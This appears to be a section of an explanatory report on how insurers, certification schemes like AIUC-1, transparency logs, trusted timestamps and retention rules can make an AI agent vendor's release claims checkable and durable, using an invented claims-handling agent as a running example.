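The vendor of the claims-handling agent wants insurance in case a customer sues it over the agent's mistakes. It applies to the liability insurer from the invented example, where an *underwriter*, who decides which risks to accept and on what terms, reads the vendor's release claim. She needs much the same information as a buyer, but she can charge more for coverage when the claim is doubtful instead of rejecting it, and her company may have to pay for the damage if the claim turns out to be false.

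### From the proposal form to the payout

The vendor first fills in a proposal form. Underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, already require answers to structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A good form would require the vendor to repeat most of its checkable release claim, including the version, the error rate, the number of complete test runs, the filter and the permitted uses.

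For a small policy, the underwriter may stop there. For a larger one, she can have an assessor check the vendor's records or test the agent. She then sets a price and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Exclusions are losses the policy doesn't cover, such as any arising from travel insurance, which the vendor never tested. Conditions are things the vendor must do to stay covered, such as keeping the payment filter on and reporting a change of hosted model within a week.

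Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* explains that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Under such a policy, the laboratory's unannounced update in January could leave the vendor without cover before anyone there knew about the update. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, which might rule out any agent built on a large language model.

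The insurer checks again after a loss to find out which version was running, whether the filter was on and whether the vendor's answers on the form were true. The policy's definitions can also matter. CSIS describes advice to security chiefs to check how their cyber and technology policies define "user", because if the word means an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue AI agent did.

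### When an answer on the form is false

In the UK, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to present its risk fairly when it applies for cover. If it doesn't, and the insurer can show that it would otherwise have refused the policy or offered different terms, the insurer has several remedies:

- If the business was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can void the policy, refuse every claim and keep the premium.
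- If the business made an honest or careless mistake but the insurer would have refused the policy, it can still void the policy, but must return the premium.
- If the insurer would have charged more, it can reduce the payout in proportion:

payout = claim × premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged

Suppose a manager forgot two runs of the vendor's full test that had worse scores, so the vendor wrote that it had run the test once. The liability insurer charged $203,000 but would have charged $406,000 if it had known about the other runs. It therefore owes half of a $1 million claim, and the vendor must pay the other $500,000. If the manager hid the runs on purpose, the insurer owes nothing.

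In the United States, an insurer can commonly cancel a policy retroactively over a false statement that mattered to its decision, though some states also require an intent to deceive. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy this way after a ransomware attack on a customer, International Control Services, alleging that the company had misstated on its application how it used multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. The company agreed to the cancellation.

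A loss may come years after the vendor fills in the form, and by then the October test logs are evidence in a dispute. The insurer needs them to prove that there were other runs, and the vendor to show that it made an honest mistake. The insurer also needs the underwriter's notes to show what she would have charged had she known about those runs.

Under the British Act, unless the policy clearly provides otherwise, an insurer generally can't use a broken condition to refuse a claim if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of that particular loss. If the payment filter was off but the loss came from a wrongful refusal, which the filter doesn't examine, the vendor may still have a valid claim, but it will need logs to prove that the refusal caused the loss.

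The vendor can protect itself on the insurance application, as in its release claim, by marking anything it knows only from the laboratory as the laboratory's statement. A buyer that copies the vendor's error rate onto an application for its own policy should likewise mark it as the vendor's statement.

### How evidence changes the price

As before, the agent handles 50,000 insurance claims a year and each serious error costs $4,000. The underwriter has seen only the brochure, so she can't tell a good agent from a bad one. She guesses that the serious-error rate has a 50% chance of being 0.05%, a 30% chance of being 0.2% and a 20% chance of being 1%. The average is 0.285%, which gives an expected loss of $570,000 a year. About 70% of that loss comes from the 20% chance that the rate is 1%.

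She then reads that the agent made one serious error in 2,000 test cases. An agent with a 1% error rate would have made about 20, so she can almost rule that out. She updates her guesses with Bayes' rule:

new chance of a rate ∝ old chance × probability of this test result at that rate

She now thinks there is an 89% chance that the rate is 0.05% and an 11% chance that it is 0.2%, which lowers the expected loss to $132,000. But her only evidence for the result is the vendor's own report. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the vendor reported the best of several runs, and treats the score as uninformative in that case, the expected loss is $241,000. An assessor can remove most of that doubt by examining the logs.

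The table also includes the buyer's own test, with no serious errors in 3,000 cases. The underwriter sets each premium so that 65% covers the expected loss and the rest covers her company's costs and profit.

| Evidence | Expected yearly loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Brochure only | $570,000 | $877,000 |
| Vendor's test report, unchecked | $241,000 | $371,000 |
| The same report, confirmed by an assessor | $132,000 | $203,000 |
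| Buyer's test: no serious errors in 3,000 cases | $102,000 | $157,000 |

Confirming the vendor's report lowers the premium by $168,000, well above the $60,000 cost of an examination. If the agent handled only 5,000 insurance claims a year, the saving would be about $17,000, less than the examination costs. The vendor's test is too small to prove that the error rate is below 0.1%, but it still makes a large difference to the price because the underwriter is pricing an average. The buyer's clean test does provide a credible upper bound of 0.1%, and even at that rate the expected loss would be only $200,000.

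All these prices depend on her first guesses. Another underwriter might give the 1% rate a 5% chance and the 0.05% rate a 65% chance. From the same brochure, he would calculate an expected loss of $285,000, half of hers.

Good evidence about each agent doesn't protect the insurer if the agents all fail together. Suppose it covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $2 million to an AI failure. Its expected payout is $2 million a year. If the failures are independent, $10 million is enough to pay every loss in more than 99.9% of years.

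Now suppose all 100 companies rely on one hosted model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing for all of them at once. The expected total loss is still $2 million a year, but if the model fails, the insurer owes $200 million. If investors want a 10% annual return on the reserve, it costs the insurer $20 million a year instead of $1 million. That is $200,000 per policyholder, whose expected loss is only $20,000. The underwriter can limit this risk by asking each applicant which model it uses and capping the insurer's total cover for any one model.

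### AIUC-1

A certificate backed by regular tests could save insurers from examining every agent from scratch. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, combines such a certificate with insurance. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates financial incentives to reduce risk, and that insurers can often require particular precautions.

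The 15 July 2026 release of AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, had 51 active requirements. AIUC attached this release to its *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders attack the agent with hostile inputs |
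| Safety | 12 | Test the agent internally before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from taking actions beyond its authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who must approve each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks |

Each requirement has more specific controls beneath it. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half optional. Which ones apply depends on what the agent can do. For example, a company that restricts an agent's tools should cap the number and value of its transactions, but human approval for sensitive actions is optional.

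An outside auditor accredited by AIUC examines the company's controls. BSI, the British standards company, does these audits. Sensiba, an American firm with provisional accreditation, says it reviews production code, settings and logs. AIUC tests the agent, then reviews the audit and test results and issues the certificate. Limebear says the whole process takes four to eight weeks.

The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an auditor examines the controls again each year. The standard requires outside tests at least every three months for hostile inputs, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, made-up information, misuse of tools and any other risks the company has defined. AIUC can revise the requirements each quarter, so a buyer should ask which version of the standard an auditor used.

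The standard covers several parts of the claims-handling vendor's release claim. The vendor would have to record its tests before deployment, obtain a sign-off, and name an approver for changes to the model, the standing instructions or the safeguards. But the standard sets no maximum error rate. If the vendor listed serious errors on insurance claims as an additional risk, outsiders would test for them every quarter. The buyer would still need to see the error rate and the scoring rules.

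In its filing, AIUC also recommends that financial firms reassess an agent after a material change, such as a change to its model version, instructions or permissions. For the two requirements on society-wide harm, the AIUC-1 standard relies on test results from the model's developer, so companies further down the supply chain that rely on an AIUC-1 certificate may be relying on the developer's own claims.

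### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced in a press release on 11 February 2026 that it was the first company with an active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 (ElevenLabs, 2026). The policy covers risks such as an agent giving a caller incorrect information. ElevenLabs' customers have deployed more than three million voice agents on its platform for jobs such as customer support and scheduling.

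The agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and ElevenLabs writes that the tests confirmed the agents were robust enough for business use. The announcement doesn't include the number of failures, their severity, or which ones the company fixed. If AIUC spread the tests evenly, there were about 417 per category. Even an agent that passed all 417 could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.7% on similar tests, at 95% confidence. The tests also simulate attacks and known AI failures, so their results wouldn't give the error rate on ordinary calls.

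ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name the insurer or give the price, the limit or the exclusions. CSIS reports that AIUC offers up to $50 million per policyholder, but that is a general maximum for its customers. ElevenLabs says the tests produce the risk profiles insurers need, but neither its announcement nor AIUC's filing explains how a test result changes the premium or whether a failed quarterly test would suspend the cover.

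A company that builds its own agent on the platform should also check whose losses the policy covers. ElevenLabs writes that such agents start up to 75% of the way towards certification, so a customer still has work to do before it can get its own certificate. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its agent in four weeks.

### AIUC's interests

Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, who compete for applicants' business. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps applicants fix their gaps before it tests them. Brundage and colleagues want to forbid this mixture of consulting and assessment in frontier AI audits.

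AIUC also helped fund AVERI, an auditing research institute. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, is lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues that audits would help insurers. AIUC would profit if people accepted that argument, though its funding of AVERI doesn't make the argument wrong.

Zeltser compares AIUC's position with that of the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. The strength of this answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Kvist says "leading insurers" provide the cover for certified companies. If they pay the losses and AIUC mainly earns fees, a bad certificate could damage AIUC's reputation and future business but cost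 it much less than the payout.

In its filing, AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance. It argues that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". That advice also applies to AIUC-1, so a buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results and check which agent, tools and model version they cover.

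### Cover for poor performance

Other insurers tie the payment more directly to a measured result. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered aiSure since 2018. According to CSIS, the underwriter and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular use, and Munich Re pays if the system performs worse than that. Munich Re also insures a mortgage-screening AI tool that it evaluated itself.

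An insurer could promise to pay if the claims-handling agent's error rate exceeded the 0.1% limit in the release claim. As with a warranty of future performance, the two sides would first have to agree on how to measure that rate.

Armilla AI, which writes policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, covers legal costs and liabilities when an AI system underperforms. *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer* gives examples such as critical errors and hallucinations that lead to damages. The company raised its maximum cover to $25 million per organisation in January (Armilla AI, 2026). Testudo, which launched its product the same month, instead covers companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. The difference between these triggers matters because a vendor's agent could become measurably less accurate without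 prompting a lawsuit, or the vendor could be sued even though its agent met the agreed rate.

Larger insurers are also adding AI cover to existing products. CFC, another specialist, wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL's 2024 extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not companies that use someone else's. CSIS points out that the excluded companies are the most likely to need the cover. They are also the hardest to assess, because neither they nor the underwriter can inspect the model.

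### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Most companies have never bought AI insurance and rely on general policies that don't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI" cover, and National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes how insurers are replacing it with exclusions, lower limits and separate AI terms.

Many of the exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), an American company that writes standard policy wording and is unrelated to the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001. The company published six forms in July 2025, for use from January 2026. The broadest of the main ones, CG 40 47, lets an insurer exclude coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The form defines generative AI to include any trained system that can create content or responses, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General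 Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

These forms apply to general liability policies, so the claims-handling vendor would probably lose little cover, because its errors mostly cause financial losses. Exclusions in professional liability policies threaten the vendor more. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a draft Philadelphia Insurance exclusion for content a technology company creates for others with generative AI, which might include the agent's proposals. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI by anyone, so the vendor could lose cover for a claim merely because a customer's lawyer alleged that AI was involved. But very broad wording can work against an insurer, since courts interpret ambiguous terms in the policyholder's favour.

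Insurers have moved quickly to get permission for such exclusions. According to CSIS, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI by April 2026. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) reported growing interest in three of the ISO forms. A review by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were already in force (cited by Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

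Insurers had filed 2,369 AI exclusions, according to Bloomberg Law, which describes their use so far as limited. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies. AIG, for example, has secured the option but says it has no current plans to use it. ISO confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, and National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* expects exclusions to spread to professional liability and directors' policies. The vendor should therefore reread its policy at each renewal.

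### Whether insurers will enforce honest claims

If insurers lose money when their customers exaggerate, they have a reason to check claims that regulators never read. Insurers have supported safety standards and testing in other industries. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape building rules. Car insurers funded an institute, established in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. An AI underwriter could charge less for a tested agent, and many business customers won't deal with an uninsured supplier.

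Fire insurers know what a warehouse fire usually costs, but AI insurers have no comparable figure. The losses CSIS cites from false AI output and copyright disputes range from 812 Canadian dollars, in a case over an Air Canada chatbot, to $1.5 billion, in Anthropic's settlement with authors. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, most answers were based on opinion rather than data. Underwriters can't set accurate discounts for precautions unless they know which ones reduce losses.

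An insurer can also protect itself without checking a vendor's claims. It can exclude AI from coverage, set a low limit or raise prices for everyone, but then an honest vendor gains little from providing better evidence. It may also rely on voiding the policy if it discovers a false answer after a loss. That punishes the vendor, but the false claim goes uncorrected until someone is harmed, and that person may then have to seek compensation from a vendor with no money.

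Competition can weaken the checks further. In a *soft market*, insurers have plenty of capital and compete for customers by lowering prices and asking for less information. An underwriter who demands a $60,000 examination may lose the vendor to a rival who accepts a signed form. The rival may have misjudged the risk, but could take years of losses to find out.

Cyber insurance gives some idea of what to expect. Over about 20 years, it grew from a few narrow policies to several billion dollars in annual American premiums, and insurers' questionnaires became a common checklist for companies' security. But Schwarcz and Wolff, in a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, conclude that cyber insurers largely failed as private regulators. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By routinely reimbursing ransom payments, they may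 have helped to finance more attacks.

CSIS argues that cyber insurers lacked shared data on incidents, standards that auditors could check, and tools to verify what their customers did. It wants governments to license independent verifiers and the US government to build an AI incident database. Schwarcz and Wolff likewise want regulators to require standard incident data instead of waiting for insurers to collect it. AIUC's filing proposes a common way to classify incidents and near misses. Better data would help insurers set prices, but it wouldn't stop them from competing by asking fewer questions.

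Insurers would also have little influence over the laboratory at the top of the supply chain. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for some intellectual-property claims. An insurer that covers a vendor's losses can usually recover no more from the laboratory than the vendor could. The laboratory therefore has little financial reason to answer the underwriter's questions, even if its model caused the loss.

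Insurers are most likely to enforce claims that they can check cheaply and that directly affect what they pay, such as the agent's version, its filter settings and its measured error rate. They have the clearest reason to do so under performance cover, because they must pay whenever the error rate exceeds the agreed limit. They have much less reason to investigate a broad claim that an agent is safe, especially if the policy excludes the worst things it could do.

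## Making assurance records hard to alter or hide

When an insurer disputes a payout two years after a release, the test logs and signed approval are often still on the vendor's own servers. By then, someone may have edited the test report to mention a risk nobody had noticed at the time, or backdated an approval. The vendor may also have given the buyer and the liability insurer different versions of the approval, each with a valid signature, or stopped mentioning an assessor's unwelcome report.

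A hash can reveal that the report was edited only if someone outside the vendor kept the original hash. A signature doesn't expose the other tricks, because the vendor can sign any text with any date. A *transparency log* helps with all of them. It is an append-only record of signed statements whose operator risks discovery if it alters or hides entries.

### From signed statement to receipt

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, describes such logs in RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, March 2026). Engineers call the design SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Birkholz and colleagues had software suppliers in mind, and their examples of statements include release approvals, SBOMs and vulnerability scans. They don't prescribe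 what an approval must contain, so a vendor could register a vague brochure instead of a checkable release claim.

The process has six steps:

1. The *issuer* writes a statement and signs it. The issuer can be the vendor or an outsider, such as an assessor. The signed part must identify both the issuer and the subject, in this case version 4.2 of the claims-handling agent.
2. The issuer, or someone acting for it, sends the signed statement to the log's operator. If the text is confidential, the statement can contain a hash of it instead.
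3. The operator checks the signature and applies its *registration policy*, the rules for what the log accepts. The policy is itself an entry in the log, so an auditor can later repeat the operator's checks.
4. The operator adds the statement to the log. From then on, nobody should be able to change, delete or reorder it.
5. The operator returns a *receipt*, a cryptographic proof that the log contains the statement.
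6. The reader receives the statement with its receipt and checks both, using the public keys of the issuer and the log. This works offline, without contacting the operator or the vendor.

The vendor can register one statement in several logs and attach a receipt from each, which protects the evidence if one operator shuts down or cheats.

RFC 9943 does not specify how a program should send requests to a log. A companion draft, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), does. Version 10, from May 2026, was a working document due to expire on 14 November, and it still cited the RFC 9943 architecture as a draft. A buyer should ask which version of the APIs draft a log's software follows, because two logs can both comply with RFC 9943 and still need different software to access them.

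### How a hash tree works

Most logs use a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree after its inventor, Ralph Merkle. It lets a reader verify that the log contains a statement without receiving every entry, which would be slow.

For a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. The operator repeats this to get two hashes, then one, called the *root*. Changing a single character in any entry changes the root.

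To prove that entry 8 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: that of entry 7, the joint hash of entries 5 and 6, and the joint hash of entries 1 to 4. The reader hashes entry 8 and combines the result with each of these in turn to compute the root. If the log's signature matches that root, entry 8 is in the tree. This kind of proof is called an *inclusion proof*. The sample receipt in RFC 9943 has the same form, with eight entries and three hashes.

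Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof:

hashes needed = log₂(number of entries), rounded up

A receipt from a log with 1,048,576 entries therefore needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, whereas the hashes of all the entries would take up about 34 megabytes. The receipt also contains the log's signature and a few labels.

An inclusion proof covers the log at one moment. A *consistency proof* shows that the operator hasn't rewritten earlier entries since then. Suppose the buyer saved the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The operator supplies the joint hashes of entries 1 to 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. The first two must combine to give the old root, and all three must combine to give the new one. If the operator had changed any of the first six entries, it couldn't find hashes that pass both tests. For a log with a million entries,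 this proof also needs only about 20 hashes.

A dishonest operator can still keep two trees, showing the buyer one that includes an embarrassing entry and the insurer one that omits it. Each tree is internally consistent, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. If they compare roots for the same number of entries, the roots will differ, and the operator's signatures on both prove that it cheated. Some log operators therefore have outside organisations, known as witnesses, check each new root against the previous one and countersign it. A log that only the vendor runs and only one customer reads gives much weaker protection, so that customer should at least save the roots it sees.

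### A release approval and its withdrawal

Suppose the claims-handling vendor uses a public log that an independent company operates. The table shows the entries for version 4.2, with invented dates.

| Registered | Issuer | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Vendor | Test plan: threshold, scoring rules, one run, results due by 31 October |
| 12 October 2026 | Vendor | Results of the test, with the hash of the full report |
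| 2 November 2026 | Vendor | Release approval, with its conditions and the hash of the SBOM |
| 14 December 2026 | Assessor | Report: October result confirmed; two serious errors in 1,000 new cases |
| 19 January 2027 | Vendor | Withdrawal: the laboratory has changed the hosted model |

The approval stays on record after the vendor withdraws it. When an issuer learns that a component's quality has changed, Birkholz and colleagues recommend registering a new statement with the same issuer and subject. Readers can then see both what the vendor claimed in November and when it withdrew that claim. The vendor can't withdraw the assessor's report because it doesn't have the assessor's key.

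Suppose the agent wrongly refused a valid insurance claim on 15 January. The vendor argues that it had already withdrawn the approval on the 12th, so the buyer shouldn't have been using the agent. The withdrawal may be dated 12 January, but the log recorded it on the 19th. The vendor might have signed it a week before registering it, since entries needn't be logged in the order they were signed. But the buyer couldn't have known about the withdrawal on the 15th unless the vendor had told them some other way.

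The offline check can miss the withdrawal, because the approval is still in the log and its receipt is still valid. A buyer who checks only the receipt in February will conclude that the approval still stands. The buyer also has to look for later statements about version 4.2, and RFC 9943 doesn't cover how readers learn of changes. The buyer could use the operator's search page, but it can omit an entry. Downloading every statement is safer and still practical, since a million statements of 2 kilobytes each come to only 2 gigabytes.

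Registering only a hash may not keep a short statement confidential. If the text is "one serious error", a competitor could hash "no serious errors", "one serious error" and similar phrases until one matched. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it. Competitors could still see how often the vendor registers a new version, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that such patterns could reveal the order in which a company built and signed its products.

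### False statements and missing ones

Recording a statement in a log doesn't make it true. If the vendor's specialists miss nine serious errors, the log will preserve the wrong score. A registered lie is riskier for the liar, who can't later deny having made it or quietly replace it, but someone still has to examine the evidence and find the lie.

Missing statements are harder to deal with, because an issuer can refuse to use a log or register only the results it likes. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise readers not to accept a signed statement without a receipt from a log they trust. A buyer can put this requirement in the contract, together with the exact issuer and subject names the vendor must use, so that an unfavourable result isn't registered under a name nobody searches for. Even then, the log won't show a test that the vendor ran and told nobody about.

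An agent with twice the permitted error rate has about a 9% chance of showing no more than one serious error in a single set of 2,000 cases. If the vendor tries five separate sets of that size and reports only the best, the chance rises to about 38%.

Registering the test plan before the results makes it easier to detect when a vendor withholds a bad result. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. The vendor's plan of 1 September commits it to one run, a fixed threshold, fixed scoring rules and a date for the results. If the vendor dislikes the score and doesn't publish it, anyone can see in November that the plan has no result. If it registers five plans and publishes one result, readers can ask what happened to the other four.

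A vendor can get around this by running the test in secret and registering a plan only once it knows the agent will pass. The plan then predates the published result but not the first real one. To prevent this, the assessor can choose the 2,000 cases and release them only after seeing the receipt for the plan. The vendor could also commit to using insurance claims that close after the plan is registered, since it can't have tested the agent on cases that don't exist yet. Both methods stop the vendor from rehearsing on the same cases, although it can still practise on similar ones.

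The plan also has to be as specific as a checkable release claim, because a vague plan would get a receipt just as easily.

### Logs already in use

The best-established logs belong to Certificate Transparency, the system that SCITT generalises. They record the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Certificate Transparency works largely because major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging, so issuers that opted out would lose their customers. No one enforces logging of AI release claims in a comparable way, though a large buyer or an insurer could.

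Some AI companies already use logs to record files and software, for example when they sign a model through Sigstore. Apple runs some of its AI features on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute, and it publishes hashes of their software in an append-only log. Its devices send requests only to servers that can prove they are running software in that log. But these entries identify files and software and don't cover test results or the reasons for a release.

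Public examples of such logs being used for AI test plans, evaluation results or release approvals are hard to find. Suppliers could register the five statements in the table with existing tools, but they have little reason to create permanent records of their failures while buyers accept approvals without receipts.

### Why signatures age

Even a log's receipts depend on digital signatures, which become less reliable over time. The certificate that links a key to its owner expires, often after one to three years, and some software then rejects the signature even though the document has not changed. Someone may steal the private key. Researchers may also find a faster way to work out private keys from public ones, which would weaken every signature of that type.

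These problems affect old signatures as well as new ones. If someone steals the vendor's signing key in 2031, they can sign a false approval and date it November 2026. A reader in 2032 then can't tell the forgery from the genuine approval, so neither is useful as evidence. To restore trust in the genuine approval, the vendor needs proof that it existed before the theft.

A *trusted timestamp* shows that a document existed by a given time. Under RFC 3161, an IETF standard from 2001, the vendor sends a hash of the document to a timestamping authority, which adds the time from its own clock, signs the combination and returns it without seeing the document. The timestamp doesn't show who wrote the document, whether it is true or what else the vendor timestamped. A vendor could therefore timestamp one report in which the agent passes and another in which it fails, and decide later which to produce.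 In a public log, both reports would leave entries.

The authority's own signature ages as well. RFC 4998, from 2007, describes how to renew such evidence before it weakens, and uses a hash tree so that one timestamp can cover thousands of documents. There are two kinds of renewal:

- **When the signature is at risk**, the vendor gets a new timestamp for the old timestamp. It doesn't have to touch the documents, so this is quick even for a large archive.
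- **When the hash method is at risk**, the vendor has to hash every document again with a stronger method, together with the earlier timestamps, and then get a new timestamp for the result.

Someone checking the evidence in 2036 confirms that each timestamp was still sound when the next one replaced it. Missing a renewal can break the chain. If the vendor waits to renew until forgery has become possible, a forger could get a fake document timestamped in the same way.

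According to Birkholz and colleagues' companion draft, a reader whose receipt carries an outdated signature can ask the log for a new receipt for the same statement in the same position, signed with the log's current key. The draft also recommends that operators keep their retired public keys available for as long as anyone may need to check an old receipt. Readers should save their own copies of those keys in case the operator goes out of business.

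An old root doesn't need a signature if enough independent people have kept a copy. From 1995, the American company Surety printed a weekly hash of its timestamp records in the *New York Times*. To backdate a document, a forger would have had to alter copies of the paper in libraries around the world.

### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

Two sets of discoveries by AI models have made renewal more urgent, and they are easy to confuse.

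On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, a newer type of signature. ML-DSA is one of the *post-quantum* standards, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The main paper describes a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. As the problems get larger, the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, explains why this doesn't break ML-DSA. At the sizes in the standard, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and nobody yet knows whether the improvements will matter in practice.

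The other discoveries remain secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies are bringing forward the replacement of their own older cryptography to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

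Neither the companies nor the US government has named the weak algorithms. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla says it understands that there has been a substantial advance in using ordinary computers to attack at least one widely used public-key system. Its engineers assume that well-resourced states might now be able to break that system.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from a warning by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This matters here because the sample receipts in both SCITT documents use one of these curves, P-256. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger keys, so he would have expected the same list of recommended algorithms without any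 new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that an algorithm's absence from that list doesn't mean it is insecure. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but replacing a signature is a small burden compared with losing ten years of evidence.

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's published research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to those standards faster. It also plans to retire the older algorithms sooner but has set no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

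The existing timetable was already too short for a ten-year signature. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which NIST had published only weeks earlier, deprecates the older public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, as EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports. An approval that the vendor signed with one of these algorithms in November 2026 and needs until November 2036 would outlast the 2035 cutoff.

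The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Method | Public evidence | For records that must last ten years |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 and Ed25519 signatures | Valsorda thinks they are probably broken or much weaker; unconfirmed | Stop using them alone; renew existing evidence now |
| P-384 and RSA-4096 signatures | Mozilla doesn't believe they are at immediate risk | A stopgap that will need renewal |
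| ML-DSA signatures | The lattice attack is far out of reach; NIST remains confident | Suitable at the highest security level, preferably with a second type |
| SLH-DSA signatures | They rest on hashes, so the lattice attack doesn't affect them | Suitable, but each takes up at least 7,856 bytes |
| SHA-256 hashes | No public sign that the new findings affect them | Still suitable |

The last row favors logs. Someone who can forge a log's signature can make a fake receipt that passes an offline check, but they can't insert the fake statement into a tree whose root other people have already saved. A reader who compares the receipt with the log itself will therefore find that the entry is missing. While the signatures are in doubt, readers should make that comparison for any statement that matters.

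The findings mean that the vendor shouldn't expect one signature of any type to last ten years. They don't show that anyone has forged a release approval, and they don't make the November approval any less accurate. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level that an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. However, NIST warns that using old and new algorithms together can add complexity, cost and security risks.

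The vendor can do most of this in an afternoon. It collects the approval, the test report, the receipts and the public keys, hashes them, and signs the list of hashes with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. It then asks the log for fresh receipts and a timestamping authority for a new timestamp, preferably under post-quantum keys. This last step may take longer because few services offer such keys yet. Mozilla notes that no publicly trusted certificate authority yet issues post-quantum certificates for websites.

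Renewal in December 2026 proves that these records existed by then. It can't rule out that someone who secretly knew of the weakness forged one of them earlier, because only a few people know how long such forgery has been possible. The buyer's own copy of the approval, saved on the day it arrived, is useful evidence on that point and doesn't depend on any signature.

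## Keeping records long enough and in a form others can use

The buyer has saved the approval, which is one short document, but the test cases, outputs and scoring sheets behind it are probably still with the vendor. If the vendor has deleted them, or kept them in a form that only an engineer who has since left could read, no signature or receipt will help.

### How long the rules require

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed retention rules, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or works as a safety component in a medical device. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 18, the supplier must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of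 the organisation that uses the system.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed these duties, but did not change the retention periods. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Commission can limit some duties, including those in Article 18, for regulated products whose own rules protect people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

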